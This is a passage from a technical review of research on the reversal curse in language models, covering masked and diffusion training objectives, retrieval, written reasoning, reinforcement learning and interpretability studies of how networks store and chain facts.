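Predicting any part of a text from any other part is harder than predicting in one direction. On the Wikipedia passages, accuracy in the trained order fell from 14% to 11%. On the biographies, reverse accuracy was still rising after 20,000 training steps, long after forward accuracy had reached 100%.

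A model that learns to swap names may also swap them where it should not. Kitouni and colleagues tested this by training models on chains such as A → B → C and asking them what comes before or after B. A model trained with entity-preserving reversal, but with no marker to set off the reversed text, gave an item from the wrong side of B in 44% of its answers. Adding markers reduced this to zero, and a model trained with random masking never made the error.

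### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion models build random masking into a full language model. LLaDA, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained from scratch, has 8 billion weights and trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each text, training draws a share t at random, hides each token with probability t, and minimises

L = −E[(1/t) · Σ log p(hidden token | visible tokens)]

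where the sum runs over the hidden tokens and E is the average over texts and masks. To answer a question, the model starts with a row of blanks, fills them all in, hides some of its guesses again and repeats.

Nie and colleagues tested LLaDA on 496 pairs of successive lines from Chinese poems, without further fine-tuning. LLaDA supplied the next line in 48.8% of cases and the previous line in 42.4%. GPT-4o scored 82.7% and 34.3%. LLaDA was modestly better at recalling the previous line but much worse at recalling the next. The models also differ in size and training data, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the objective's effect than the one within GLM.

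Jeon and colleagues made a closer comparison by fine-tuning five models on facts in one direction only. In both versions of a parent–child test, LLaDA and Dream, another diffusion model, answered 44–54% of the reversed questions correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3.5 4B answered 0.5–16%. On questions in the trained direction, the diffusion models scored 62–88% and the two Qwen models scored 89–100%. The parents and children are real people, so the models may have learned some of the answers in pretraining. The gap between the trained and reversed directions is smaller in the diffusion models but still present, and *DiffER* (2026) proposes a further remedy for the reversal curse in such models.

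### Why seeing every order is not enough

Jeon and colleagues point out that random masking does not fully explain this success. Hiding A in "A is B" gives "___ is B", which trains the model to recover A when B is on the right. The reverse question has the form "B is ___", with B on the left. The model could learn the first prediction perfectly but store it in a way that only works when B is on the right.

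Their analysis of a one-layer masked diffusion model shows why this need not happen. When the network fills a blank, each visible token adds to the score of every possible answer. The contribution of B to the score of A is

α · Y[A, B]

where Y[A, B] is the strength with which B supports A, and α is the attention that the blank pays to B. In common designs, a token's position affects α but not Y. Training on "___ is B" raises Y[A, B] by at least ηα(1 − p(A)), where η is the learning rate. "B is ___" then draws on the same entry with a different α. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that training has raised the entry to 10, and that B receives 60% of the attention when it is on the right and 40% when it is on the left. It then adds 6 to the score of A in the first case and 4 in the second.

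Next-token training on the same sentence changes Y[B, A] instead and leaves Y[A, B] alone, just as in the simple table of weights.

To answer the reverse question, the model must still attend enough to B. Most current models encode position with rotary position embedding. Jeon and colleagues prove that, with this method, the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average, with a correlation of at least 0.34 for equal distances of up to 50 tokens. The proof assumes a particular statistical relation between the vectors that determine attention, and they do not claim that this relation holds in real models. For ALiBi, which only adds a distance term to each score, the correlation is exactly 1.

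They tested the account on one-layer models that learned pairs of letters in one order, with filler around them. These are the results for sequences of ten tokens:

| Objective | Position encoding | Trained order | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | GPT-2 style | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Masked diffusion | Learned absolute positions | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Masked diffusion | Rotary | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| Masked diffusion | ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% |

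The last three rows share an objective, yet reverse accuracy ranges from 11.5% to 99.8%. The model with absolute position encodings does worst, as the theory predicts, because the position becomes part of the token's vector, so the network represents B on the left slightly differently from B on the right. Training a model to predict tokens in any order is therefore not enough, because how much of the learning transfers to the reverse direction also depends on the network's design.

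This test has no relation word, so a model that linked the two letters in any arrangement would score 100%. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child", or what stops it from reversing a statement that has no valid reverse. They found the signs the theory predicts in LLaDA and Dream, including a rising probability for the reverse answer during forward-only fine-tuning, but their proofs cover only one layer.

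### Taking the missing prediction away again

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared masked language modelling, the BERT objective, with masked fine-tuning on four sets of invented facts. In each set, training gave some facts in both directions, to teach the model that the relation is reversible, and the test facts only forward. With next-token prediction, reverse accuracy was near zero throughout. The table gives the three sets for which they could also run the removal test:

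| Facts | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Source never a prediction target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols, trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

For the last column, the researchers still hid relation words and targets but never the source. The model had access to every word of the sentence, and from both sides with masked language modelling, but it never recovered the source. Together with the GLM results, this shows that training the model to predict the source causes its ability to reverse, since adding those predictions restores the ability and removing them eliminates it.

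The first two columns can't be used to rank the objectives, because the models and masking rates differed. On the nonsense and celebrity facts, the tests of masked language modelling used BERT-Large, which has 340 million weights and attention in both directions. The tests of masked fine-tuning used Gemma-3 4B, a left-to-right chat model about twelve times as large. The masking rate was 15% for BERT and varied from 5% to 95% for Gemma. Only the simple symbols allow a fair comparison, and both methods almost always succeeded on them.

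Those symbols also allowed a finer test, because each fact has just three tokens. In masked fine-tuning, every variant that sometimes hid the source gave some correct reversals. In masked language modelling, hiding only the source did not reliably produce correct reversals, and the model had to be trained to predict both source and target. This is consistent with Jeon and colleagues' claim that the right prediction target is necessary but may not be sufficient.

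The rule also applies to the trained direction. When the researchers hid sources and relations but never the target, the model scored 0% on completing "A > ___", although the target, B, was visible at every training step. Coda-Forno and colleagues call this a prediction bias, meaning that a model doesn't learn to produce a word it has only used to predict other words. They note that developers often train chat models to predict only the answers in a conversation, so the models may not learn to produce facts in the questions.

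### One fact or two entries

A model that answers in both directions might store the fact once, or separately for each direction. To find out, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the network's internal state as it gave its answer, and measured the angle between the states for a fact and its reverse. If both directions used one representation, these two states should be closer to each other than to the states for other facts. Averaged over twenty facts, the states for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart under both objectives.

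The states for a fact and its reverse can be far apart and still be related in a regular way, for example if the same shift always leads from one to the other. To test for this, the researchers subtracted the state for each reversed fact from the state for the forward one, and trained a linear classifier to tell these differences from differences between two separate facts. After masked fine-tuning, the classifier did no better than chance when the two separate facts were unrelated. After masked language modelling, it mainly failed when they had the same source. The researchers conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

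The evidence for this is only suggestive. The researchers acknowledge that a linear classifier cannot rule out a more complicated mapping from one direction to the other. The recorded states also come from just before the network produces the target in one case and the source in the other, so they could differ even if both drew on a shared memory elsewhere in the network. The distances show stronger grouping by source after masked fine-tuning, but the researchers interpret the classifier results as showing stronger grouping after masked language modelling.

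Storing the two directions of a fact in separate entries would fit the theory of Jeon and colleagues, although they describe storage as shared. In their one-layer model, the forward fact is in Y[B, A] and the reverse is in Y[A, B]. The sharing is between the two positions of B, which use the same entry.

### Teaching a reversal and inferring one

All of these methods include a version of the reverse question in the training on each fact. For example, to fill the blank in "___ directed A Journey Through Time", the model must predict the director from the title. The results confirm that next-token training leaves out this prediction, but they do not show that a model can work out the reverse of a fact it has only practised forwards. The same is true of training on reversals that a model has drawn from its prompt, because they supply the missing prediction as extra text. The identity statements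 of Ma and colleagues are different because none of them requires the model to predict the source from the target's name.

The models did more than memorise pairs of names. After training them on "femp are more dangerous than glon", Coda-Forno and colleagues gave them incomplete sentences that reversed the relation, such as "glon are more dangerous than ___". A model that had only linked the two words would answer "femp", and the models never did. The models also learned to answer a question in a form that training had not used for that fact. The researchers grant that, judged by behaviour alone, one could call this a successful inference.

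To test for inference, as with the identity statements, researchers would give the extra training on only half of the facts and ask reversed questions about the other half. The nearest results suggest that the training would not help with the other half. When Golovneva and colleagues and Coda-Forno and colleagues trained models on next-token prediction, many facts appeared in both directions, but the models still failed to reverse those that appeared in only one.

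Answering two-hop questions would take more than training a model to predict in both directions. Hiding words in "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" can train the model to predict any word in each sentence from the others, but it doesn't train the model to predict "Showing" from "Russ".

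## Recalling trained facts into the context before answering

Putting the trained fact back into the prompt is an alternative to changing the training objective. If the inference then succeeds, the model's difficulty was in using the fact from its weights. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on facts such as "X is the mother of Y", accuracy on reversed questions was 1%, compared with 100% when the original facts came just before the question. Accuracy on two-hop questions was 95% with both facts in the prompt.

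When a researcher or a search program supplies the sentence, a correct answer shows that the model can use it, but not that the model's weights held it. The weights almost certainly held the sentence if the model wrote it from memory.

### Facts that training never put to use

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues claim that a network trained on a text encodes what the task in that text uses, but not what the text could contribute to other tasks. They expect this even when the network could predict that another question might come up and could answer it if the text were in its context. Examples include reversal and their codebook task, which doesn't involve reversing anything.

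Lampinen and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from random weights on documents about 4,096 uniquely named codebooks. Each codebook is a table that replaces each of 40 symbols with one of 128 others. There are three kinds of document. Definitions list a codebook's pairs, exercises give a string of symbols followed by its encoding, and combined documents contain both. For some codebooks, certain pairs appear in the definitions but never in an exercise. For instance, a definition might list "a: q" although no exercise for that codebook encodes an "a".

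| Test on such a codebook | Result without retrieval |
|---|---|
| Recite the definition, including "a: q" | Succeeds |
| Encode a new string of practised symbols from memory | Succeeds |
| Encode unpractised symbols with the definition in the prompt | Succeeds |
| Encode unpractised symbols from memory | Near zero |

The definition puts "a" before "q", and the exercise also goes from "a" to "q", so the order of training cannot explain the failure. The network had learned the pair well enough to recite it, but had not been trained to encode with it. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' networks could recall a fact but could not use it as the second hop of a two-hop question without practice.

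The reversal data set has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each relation with an inverse, which makes 20,000 forward facts. The training data included all of them and the reversals of all but 200, so 99% of the facts appeared in both directions. The network could recall the other 200 facts in the forward direction and could reverse facts in its prompt, but it scored near zero when it had to reverse those 200 from memory. A shortage of examples might explain the failure on the celebrity data, but it can hardly explain this one.

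More repetition does not seem to help either. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, a model with 4 billion weights was trained on repeated statements of a fact. Training it for 192 steps instead of 24 did not make it better at applying the fact or combining it with others.

Lampinen and colleagues found that networks can sometimes generalise from their weights. On a hierarchy of categories like the one used with Gemini, a network without retrieval did fairly well on reversals when it could rely on associations, such as the fact that similar entities have similar properties. Its accuracy fell when the wrong options came from the same branch of the hierarchy as the correct one and shared most of its properties.

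### Supplying the right document

Lampinen and colleagues trained a second set of networks with oracle retrieval to test whether they could make the missing inferences when the facts were in the context. An oracle is a procedure with advance information about which documents are relevant. In the text tasks, it placed at least one relevant training document before each question, along with unrelated documents chosen at random. The network had to find the useful document in its context, but it did not have to search the whole training set.

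With oracle retrieval, the networks did very well on both the missing reversals and the codebook symbols they had not practised. The extra text alone does not explain this, because networks without retrieval still failed when they trained on much larger batches of documents. On the reversal task, networks that received only irrelevant documents also failed.

The benefit of oracle retrieval depended on what else was in the training data. Some training documents require inference within the text, for example by stating a relation in one direction and then in the other. When Lampinen and colleagues left such documents out, the networks with oracle retrieval scored only about 12% on the missing reversals and about 6% on the unpractised symbols, though these networks still did well on the tests that matched their training.

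This is surprising at first, because retrieval also operated during training, so the networks often had a relevant document in context while they learned to predict an answer. One possible reason is that a network can memorise the answers in its training set instead of learning to derive them from the retrieved text. The result is consistent with that for GPT-2, which needed practice before it could reverse a relation in its prompt. Retrieval turns the task into inference in context, which helps only if the network has already learned to make that kind of inference. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that a lack of such practice also explains why retrieval helped only a little on the hierarchy of categories.

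They found the same pattern in agents that navigate mazes. Each maze contained 20 objects, of which 15 served as destinations in training. The agents often passed the other five but never had to go to them. Retrieving earlier episodes from the same maze made the agents better at reaching those five, although they were still much worse at this than at reaching trained destinations. In one version, retrieval helped only if the oracle chose a path that also started at or near the agent's current position.

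### The search that the oracle leaves out

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately avoided the problem of finding the right document. Finding it would be easy in their codebook task, because the question names the codebook and the definition starts with the same name.

A reversal is harder. Suppose training contains "dax are fiercer than fep", and the question is what fep are meeker than. A word search for "fep" finds the sentence whether the name comes first or last, so it avoids the reversal curse. But each entity in the data set is the source of 20 facts and, on average, the target of another 20, so the search returns about 40 facts. Searching for "meeker" as well would miss the right sentence, which contains "fiercer". The search would have to treat the two words as inverses, or return all 40 facts and leave the selection to the network. In a collection the size of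 the internet, a search for a common name would return millions of sentences.

Even perfect retrieval does not guarantee a correct inference. *Composition Collapse* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on invented facts about kinship, numbers and space, with all the facts in the prompt. Failure to combine the facts remained the main source of error, even when the model could use them separately.

### Where recall can start

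A model can also retrieve facts for itself by writing them out before it answers. It can recall its training facts only in the direction it learned them, so what matters is whether the question names an entity from which such recall can start. Suppose a model has learned "Socrates taught Plato", "Plato taught Aristotle" and "Aristotle taught Alexander", each in that order only:

| Step | "Whom did Plato's pupil teach?" | "Who taught Aristotle?" |
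|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start from Plato and recall "Plato taught Aristotle" | Start from Aristotle and recall "Aristotle taught Alexander", which doesn't help |
| 2 | Continue from Aristotle and recall "Aristotle taught Alexander" | Guess Socrates, recall "Socrates taught Plato" and reject him |
| 3 | Answer "Alexander" | Guess Plato, recall "Plato taught Aristotle" and answer "Plato" |

The two-hop question mentions Plato, so the model can start from him and use each recalled fact as the starting point for the next. It needs only two recalls, however many people it knows about. This is why chain of thought worked so well on the fine-tuned facts of Balesni and colleagues. A model can solve many syllogisms in the same way. To work out whether dogs are warm-blooded, it can recall that dogs are mammals and then that mammals are warm-blooded.

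The reversal names only the target, so the model has to guess possible sources and check each one. This is a written version of the Bayes calculation over candidate names, and it can go wrong in three ways. The model may never guess the right name, it may fail to recall what that person did, or it may wrongly accept someone else first. If these errors are independent, the chance of success is roughly

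c · v · (1 − f)ᵏ

where c is the chance that the right name is among the guesses, v is the chance of recognising it, f is the chance of wrongly accepting any one wrong candidate, and k is the number of wrong candidates the model checks first. With made-up values of c = 0.6, v = 0.8, f = 0.02 and k = 20, the model succeeds 32% of the time. Without any false acceptances it would succeed 48% of the time, so a 2% error rate per candidate removes a third of the successes.

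Jeon and colleagues also caution that chain of thought can help a model use evidence already available to it, but doesn't guarantee that the model can retrieve a forward fact when asked the reversed question.

### Training a model to recall before it answers

Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether a model can learn this kind of recall through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already wrote out its reasoning on some problems, and trained it in three stages:

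1. They fine-tuned it on invented facts.
2. They fine-tuned it on a few examples of how to search its memory, written by another Gemini model that had the right answers. For the hierarchy of categories, they set aside ten questions for this.
3. They applied reinforcement learning to questions about the facts, rewarding correct answers. The hierarchy had 974 such questions.

On syllogisms, the resulting model did about as well as a model with the entire training set in its prompt. It also did much better than models without written reasoning on reversals it could solve by another route through the facts. On strict reversals, where no other route exists, it did much worse than the prompted model. One would expect this difference if the model can recall facts only in their trained direction.

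The comparison models also went through reinforcement learning but had to answer without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning improved them considerably, so a comparison with plain fine-tuning would have exaggerated the effect of the reasoning.

The skill carried over to new facts. Chaudhry and colleagues included a second hierarchy in the initial fine-tuning but left it out of the reasoning examples and the reinforcement learning. The model did about as well on it as on the first, whereas the gains from adding inferences to the training text had not carried over. The model had therefore learned a procedure, not just a set of answers. However, the second hierarchy had the same shape as the first and was tested with the same kinds of questions, so the experiment does not show how far the procedure carries over to other kinds of knowledge.

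### Looking for the free-diver

The celebrity data include examples of this search. Chaudhry and colleagues selected people whose descriptions in the training data always put the name first. They used thirty of these people for reinforcement learning and tested the model on another thirty. One question asked for the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken.

In a successful attempt, the model wrote down one name after another with the description it remembered for each, so it never had to recall a name from a description. It rejected an architect, a hoverboard racer and a novelist, and went through more than twenty people before it reached Dominic Mullins and recalled that he was the diver. It then checked several more people, including another free-diver whose description did not mention the Kraken, and answered "Dominic Mullins".

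Some of the facts the model recalled in this attempt were probably wrong. It named two people as the author of the same mystery series and two as the archaeologist who unearthed the same ancient city, although each description was supposed to fit only one person. These mistakes did not lead to a wrong answer because neither description resembled the one in the question, but a mistake about a diver could have.

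The model's strategy came partly from the instructions for writing the reasoning examples. These required the other Gemini model to recall only facts whose main subject was the entity it was thinking about, so it could not recall "A did B" while thinking about B. If this failed, it was to guess other entities and check them. The instructions also asked for occasional confident mistakes followed by corrections, which may explain some of the false starts in the model's reasoning.

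With this training, the model answered some strict reversals correctly, whereas plain fine-tuning had failed. Accuracy was low with a single attempt and rose with more attempts. All of these results come from a closed set of 120 people. Listing candidates is practical at that scale, but identifying one person among millions would require the model to narrow down the candidates first.

The celebrity test has a possible weakness. A rewarded attempt may mention people who appear later in the test, and reinforcement learning could then make their names or descriptions easier to recall. Chaudhry and colleagues prevented this in the hierarchy experiment by using different prompt openings for the two sets of facts, but not in the celebrity experiment. They doubt it mattered, because single-attempt accuracy was very close to the score for strict reversals in the second hierarchy.

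### Practice on other people's reversals

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* reports some transfer from a different kind of training. A model with 1.5 billion weights first memorised facts in the forward direction and was then trained on the reversals of only some of them. Its accuracy on the remaining reversals for the "mother" relation rose from 0% to 26%.

This is a partial exception to the usual finding that training on some reversals does not help with others. The order of training may have mattered, since Feng and colleagues also found that models generalised better when they learned facts before their implications. But order alone is not enough, because Allen-Zhu and Li's models also learned the facts first and still failed on new people.

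### What reinforcement learning can bring to the surface

Reinforcement learning can improve recall even when the model writes no reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) applied it to three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, rewarding correct short answers to factual questions. They removed test questions that asked about the same facts as the training questions. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, accuracy rose from 30% to 46% for Llama 3.1 8B and by 13 to 14 percentage points for the other two models.

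Most of these gains came from answers the models could already produce occasionally. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training, then looked at the questions where a model's most probable answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning corrected about 84% of these if at least 65 of the samples had been right, but only 6 to 13% if none had. With 256 attempts, the original models could usually find the answers the trained models gave in one attempt.

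This limits what the method could do for an invented fact trained in one direction. If the right name almost never appears in answer to the reversed question, there are hardly any correct attempts to reward. The models did not improve meaningfully on SimpleQA, a set of difficult questions on which they began with 4 to 5% accuracy. Written reasoning partly avoids this obstacle, because the model can reach the name by listing people instead of recalling it from the description.

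### Reasoning models and facts from Wikipedia

Written reasoning helps more with reversals of real facts. When Calderon and colleagues let GPT-5 reason before answering, its accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on reverse questions and 12 points on direct ones. The gap between the two fell from 9 points to 2.

Guessing and checking may explain part of this improvement, but written reasoning also helps with questions that involve neither a reversal nor several steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why, using models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a set of difficult questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The extra computation therefore helped even though the repeated text contained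 no information.

The content of the reasoning helped as well. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning when they allowed the model many attempts. Related facts apparently make the right answer easier to recall even if it does not follow from them. However, reasoning that contained invented facts was much more likely to end in a wrong answer.

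Models do not always use this ability fully unless prompted to. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not, by default, reason as well as they can on recall questions, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning.

The near disappearance of GPT-5's gap is therefore weak evidence that reasoning can reverse a fact learned in only one direction. Pretraining may have supplied both directions, in which case reasoning only helps the model find a reverse link already in its weights. A model trained on invented facts in only one direction may have no such link.

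## What measurements inside the network say about storage

Training experiments alone cannot show whether a model that learned a fact in one direction stores any link in the other direction. Some researchers have therefore looked inside the network by disturbing its internal states, estimating the effect of individual training texts, and measuring how many facts a network of a given size can hold.

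### A memory with the source as its key

In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. In 2021 Geva and others proposed that feed-forward layers work as key-value memories, which respond to a certain input (the key) with a stored output (the value).

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where such a memory supplies a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion weights, 1,000 prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (answer: Seattle). Adding noise to the tokens of the subject, here "Space Needle", lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then repeated the noisy run, resetting one internal state at a time to its normal value. Resetting the layer 15 state at the subject's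 last token recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring the contribution of the feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues infer that a feed-forward layer in the middle of the network receives a vector k that stands for the subject and returns a vector v that carries facts about it. If W is the layer's output matrix, then

W k = v

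In "Plato taught Aristotle", the key comes from Plato, and Aristotle is part of the value. The question "Who taught Aristotle?" produces a key for Aristotle, so the layer returns whatever training stored under that key. In the simplest case, multiplying the value by the transposed matrix Wᵀ would recover Plato's key, so the matrix does contain the pairing, but a transformer never runs the layer backwards.

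To test the account, Meng and colleagues wrote new facts into a single layer. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they changed the matrix to

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Here k\* is the key for the Space Needle, C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and Λ is a vector chosen so that Ŵk\* equals the new value. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by Λ(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k), which is close to zero if k has little in common with k\*. The edit therefore hardly affects what the layer returns for "Paris". On 10,000 test facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did almost as well (99.6%), so the result shows that a layer can hold a fact in this form but doesn't show that pretraining put it there.

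Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how a fact gets from the subject to the answer. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-weight GPT-J on prompts that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). Early feed-forward layers add related information to the state at the subject's last token. By the upper layers, close to half of the 50 words that score highest in this state appear in Wikipedia text about the subject. Information about the relation then reaches the last position of the prompt, and attention in the upper layers uses it to extract the right attribute from the subject's state. When the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%.

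This readout occurred in about 70% of the predictions. The attention heads that performed it often encoded links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so facts are not stored only in feed-forward layers. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "relation heads", which attend to the relation word and raise the probability of many attributes that fit it, whoever the subject is. The paper's preliminary results suggest that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Such heads could help explain why a fine-tuned model asked who directed an invented film names one of the other invented people. They would raise the probability of many people's names, and nothing in the weights links the film to the right one.

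### How a network uses facts in its prompt

A fact in context needs no such memory. Both names are in the prompt, and the positions of the question can attend to either.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, worked out the procedure in a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. Each input contained five two-hop chains, written as pairs of symbols, and ended with the first symbol of one chain. The network had to give the last symbol of that chain. Because the researchers reassigned the symbols for every input, the weights could hold a procedure but no facts. With names in place of symbols, the trained network handles "Plato taught Aristotle", "Aristotle taught Alexander" and the query "Plato" as follows:

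| Layer | What attention does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each pupil's position copies the name of the teacher before it, so "Aristotle" also carries "Plato" |
| 2 | The query finds the position that carries "Plato" and copies "Aristotle" from it |
| 3 | The query finds the position that carries "Aristotle" and copies "Alexander" from it |

When the researchers skipped the feed-forward layers, accuracy stayed nearly the same, so attention does all the work here.

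The first step in the table would also support reversals, though Guo and colleagues did not test them. After that step, one position holds both names. A forward question matches the copied name and reads the original, and a reverse question would match the original and read the copy. In a key-value memory, however, only one of the two names can be the key.

Networks learn this procedure in stages. For about the first 400 training steps, the three-layer network learned only to tell final symbols from bridge symbols, and guessed among the five final ones. After about 800 steps, it abruptly began to follow the right chain. Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, seemed stuck at the guessing stage. Guo and colleagues gave it short texts that stated two linked facts and left the conclusion for it to complete. One kind named a man's child and that child's child, and the model had to say whose grandfather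 the man was. Adding one unrelated chain to the prompt halved the probability of the right answer and made the unrelated chain's answer about as likely.

Fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain fixed this, even for prompts with four distracting chains. With one distracting chain, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B performed similarly to Llama 2, but with several they favoured the right answer more. The tests used base models that are small by 2026 standards and did not let them write out intermediate steps. The results agree with those on GPT-2, which also needed practice before it could reverse a relation in its prompt.

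### The influence of a sentence in the wrong order

Berglund and colleagues cite *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) as evidence on word order in pretraining. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", the most influential training texts contained both that phrase and George Washington's name, consistently in that order.

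The researchers then wrote their own training sentences about an invented president and estimated their influence on the completion of "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with "Zorald Pfaff":

| Training sentence | Estimated influence |
|---|---|
| Same order, in various wordings | High |
| Same order, with the name removed | Near zero |
| Name first, then the office | Much lower |
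| Name first, with the office removed | About the same as with the office |

The last two rows show that a sentence with the name first has some influence, but none of it comes from what the sentence states about Pfaff, because the bare name has as much influence. A second invented fact, about a substance called gleem, gave the same pattern, as did translation. For a prompt asking for a Chinese translation, putting the Chinese before the English in the training text generally cut its influence at least tenfold. In the example the paper prints, the score fell only from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Chinese text alone scored 0.020.

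Grosse and colleagues suggest that this happens because a network processes the words it has already read from its lowest layers upwards, but must predict the next word in its highest layers. A sentence that starts with "George Washington" therefore trains the lower layers to represent him, while a sentence that ends with his name trains the upper layers to produce it. Unless the layers share weights, changing the lower layers does not directly change the upper ones, or vice versa.

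The method describes small changes to the weights of a finished model, and the researchers caution that it may miss effects that build up over a whole training run. But it applies to large pretrained models. According to Berglund and colleagues, it predicts that such a model would fail to reverse any fact that its pretraining text gave in only one order.

### A bridge entity that arrives too late

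The same division between lower and upper layers affects two-hop questions, even though they use both facts in the forward direction. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tested six Llama and Pythia models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, on questions about real people and works, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" (Yoko Ono). It left out questions that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer".

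To see when a model identifies the bridge entity, John Lennon, researchers copied its internal state at the word "Imagine" into a different prompt that makes the model describe what the state represents. The description named the bridge entity in 41 to 78% of cases, mostly when the state came from an early layer. The final answer appeared later, at the last word of the question.

They compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. Three other models showed smaller differences in the same direction. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, however, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures, so timing cannot fully explain why models fail.

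In a more direct test, called back-patching, the researchers took a state from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the network continue. This gives the network a second pass through layers it has already used, much as looped transformers do by design. Back-patching produced the right answer for 32 to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position. In those cases the network had stored the second fact, but apparently not in the layers that remained after it identified John Lennon.

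These percentages are upper limits. Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some repairs may be due to chance. They say that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

### Counting the copies

The back-patching results fit Wang and colleagues' account of grokking, in which a network that chains facts needs a second copy of them in its upper layers. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) looked for the second copy by measuring the most a network can learn. Allen-Zhu and Li had estimated that a well-trained transformer stores about two bits of factual information per weight.

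Johnston and colleagues invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people, each with 17 random relations to other people and four further properties. In a world of 1,000 people, naming one person takes about 10 bits. Leaving aside the four properties and the people's own names, the three possible methods need very different amounts of storage:

| Method of answering two-hop questions | Bits per person | Weights needed for 1,000 people |
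|---|---|---|
| One copy of each fact, used for either hop | 170 | 85,000 |
| Two copies of each fact, one per hop | 340 | 170,000 |
| Every two-hop answer memorised separately | 2,890 | 1.4 million |

The researchers trained small transformers, with 250,000 to 15 million weights, and compared how much they learned with these budgets. Without chain of thought, the results best fit the budget for storing two copies of the facts. With chain of thought, the networks learned more than they could have if they had stored two copies, and came close to the one-copy budget. This would be expected if writing down the bridge entity lets the model use the same stored facts twice.

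Accuracy on new questions supported the same conclusion. Without chain of thought, the networks could answer two-hop questions that combined facts in new ways only if each fact had been used in the same hop during training. With chain of thought, they could also use a second fact that had never appeared in a two-hop training question, but they still failed on questions starting with a person who had never come first in such a question.

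The evidence from storage is less firm than it looks in the table. The networks that learned only single facts reached about 1.6 bits per weight instead of two, and the measured curves bent in ways the simple theory does not predict. The researchers also trained linear classifiers to read the bridge entity from the networks' internal states. The classifiers did no better on networks that could chain facts than on networks that had memorised the answers. That result conflicts with the second-copy explanation only if a linear classifier reliably finds the bridge entity whenever a network uses one, and Johnston and colleagues doubt that it does.

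The two copies of a fact are stored at different depths, but both map the source to the target. A network with two copies of "Plato taught Aristotle" could use the fact in either hop of a two-hop question and still be unable to answer "Who taught Aristotle?"

### Reversal with one vector per entity

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found conditions in which ordinary transformers learn to reverse facts. They represented each entity and each relation as a single unit with its own trainable vector, rather than by name, and the network had to predict the target entity from the source entity and the relation.

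For the larger group of entities, training included every fact in both directions, to teach the model six relations and their inverses. For the smaller group, training included each fact in only one direction, chosen at random, and the test used the other direction. The model therefore had to apply a rule learned from other entities to answer correctly. The earlier experiments that restored reversal by adding the missing prediction did not require this.

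Wang and Sun scored the networks by mean reciprocal rank. Each question counts 1 if the network ranks the right answer first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on, and the network's score is the average. The scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.98 for networks with 1 to 18 layers and 2,500 to 100,000 entities in the larger group. A score of 0.81 means that the right answer came first at least 62% of the time, because any lower rank counts at most ½. The scores are slightly inflated, since they come from the point in training that did best on the test questions.

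Wang and Sun then gave every entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Ordinary next-token training now gave 0.0% accuracy on the reversed facts, regardless of the network's depth or whether it used the same vectors for input and output tokens.

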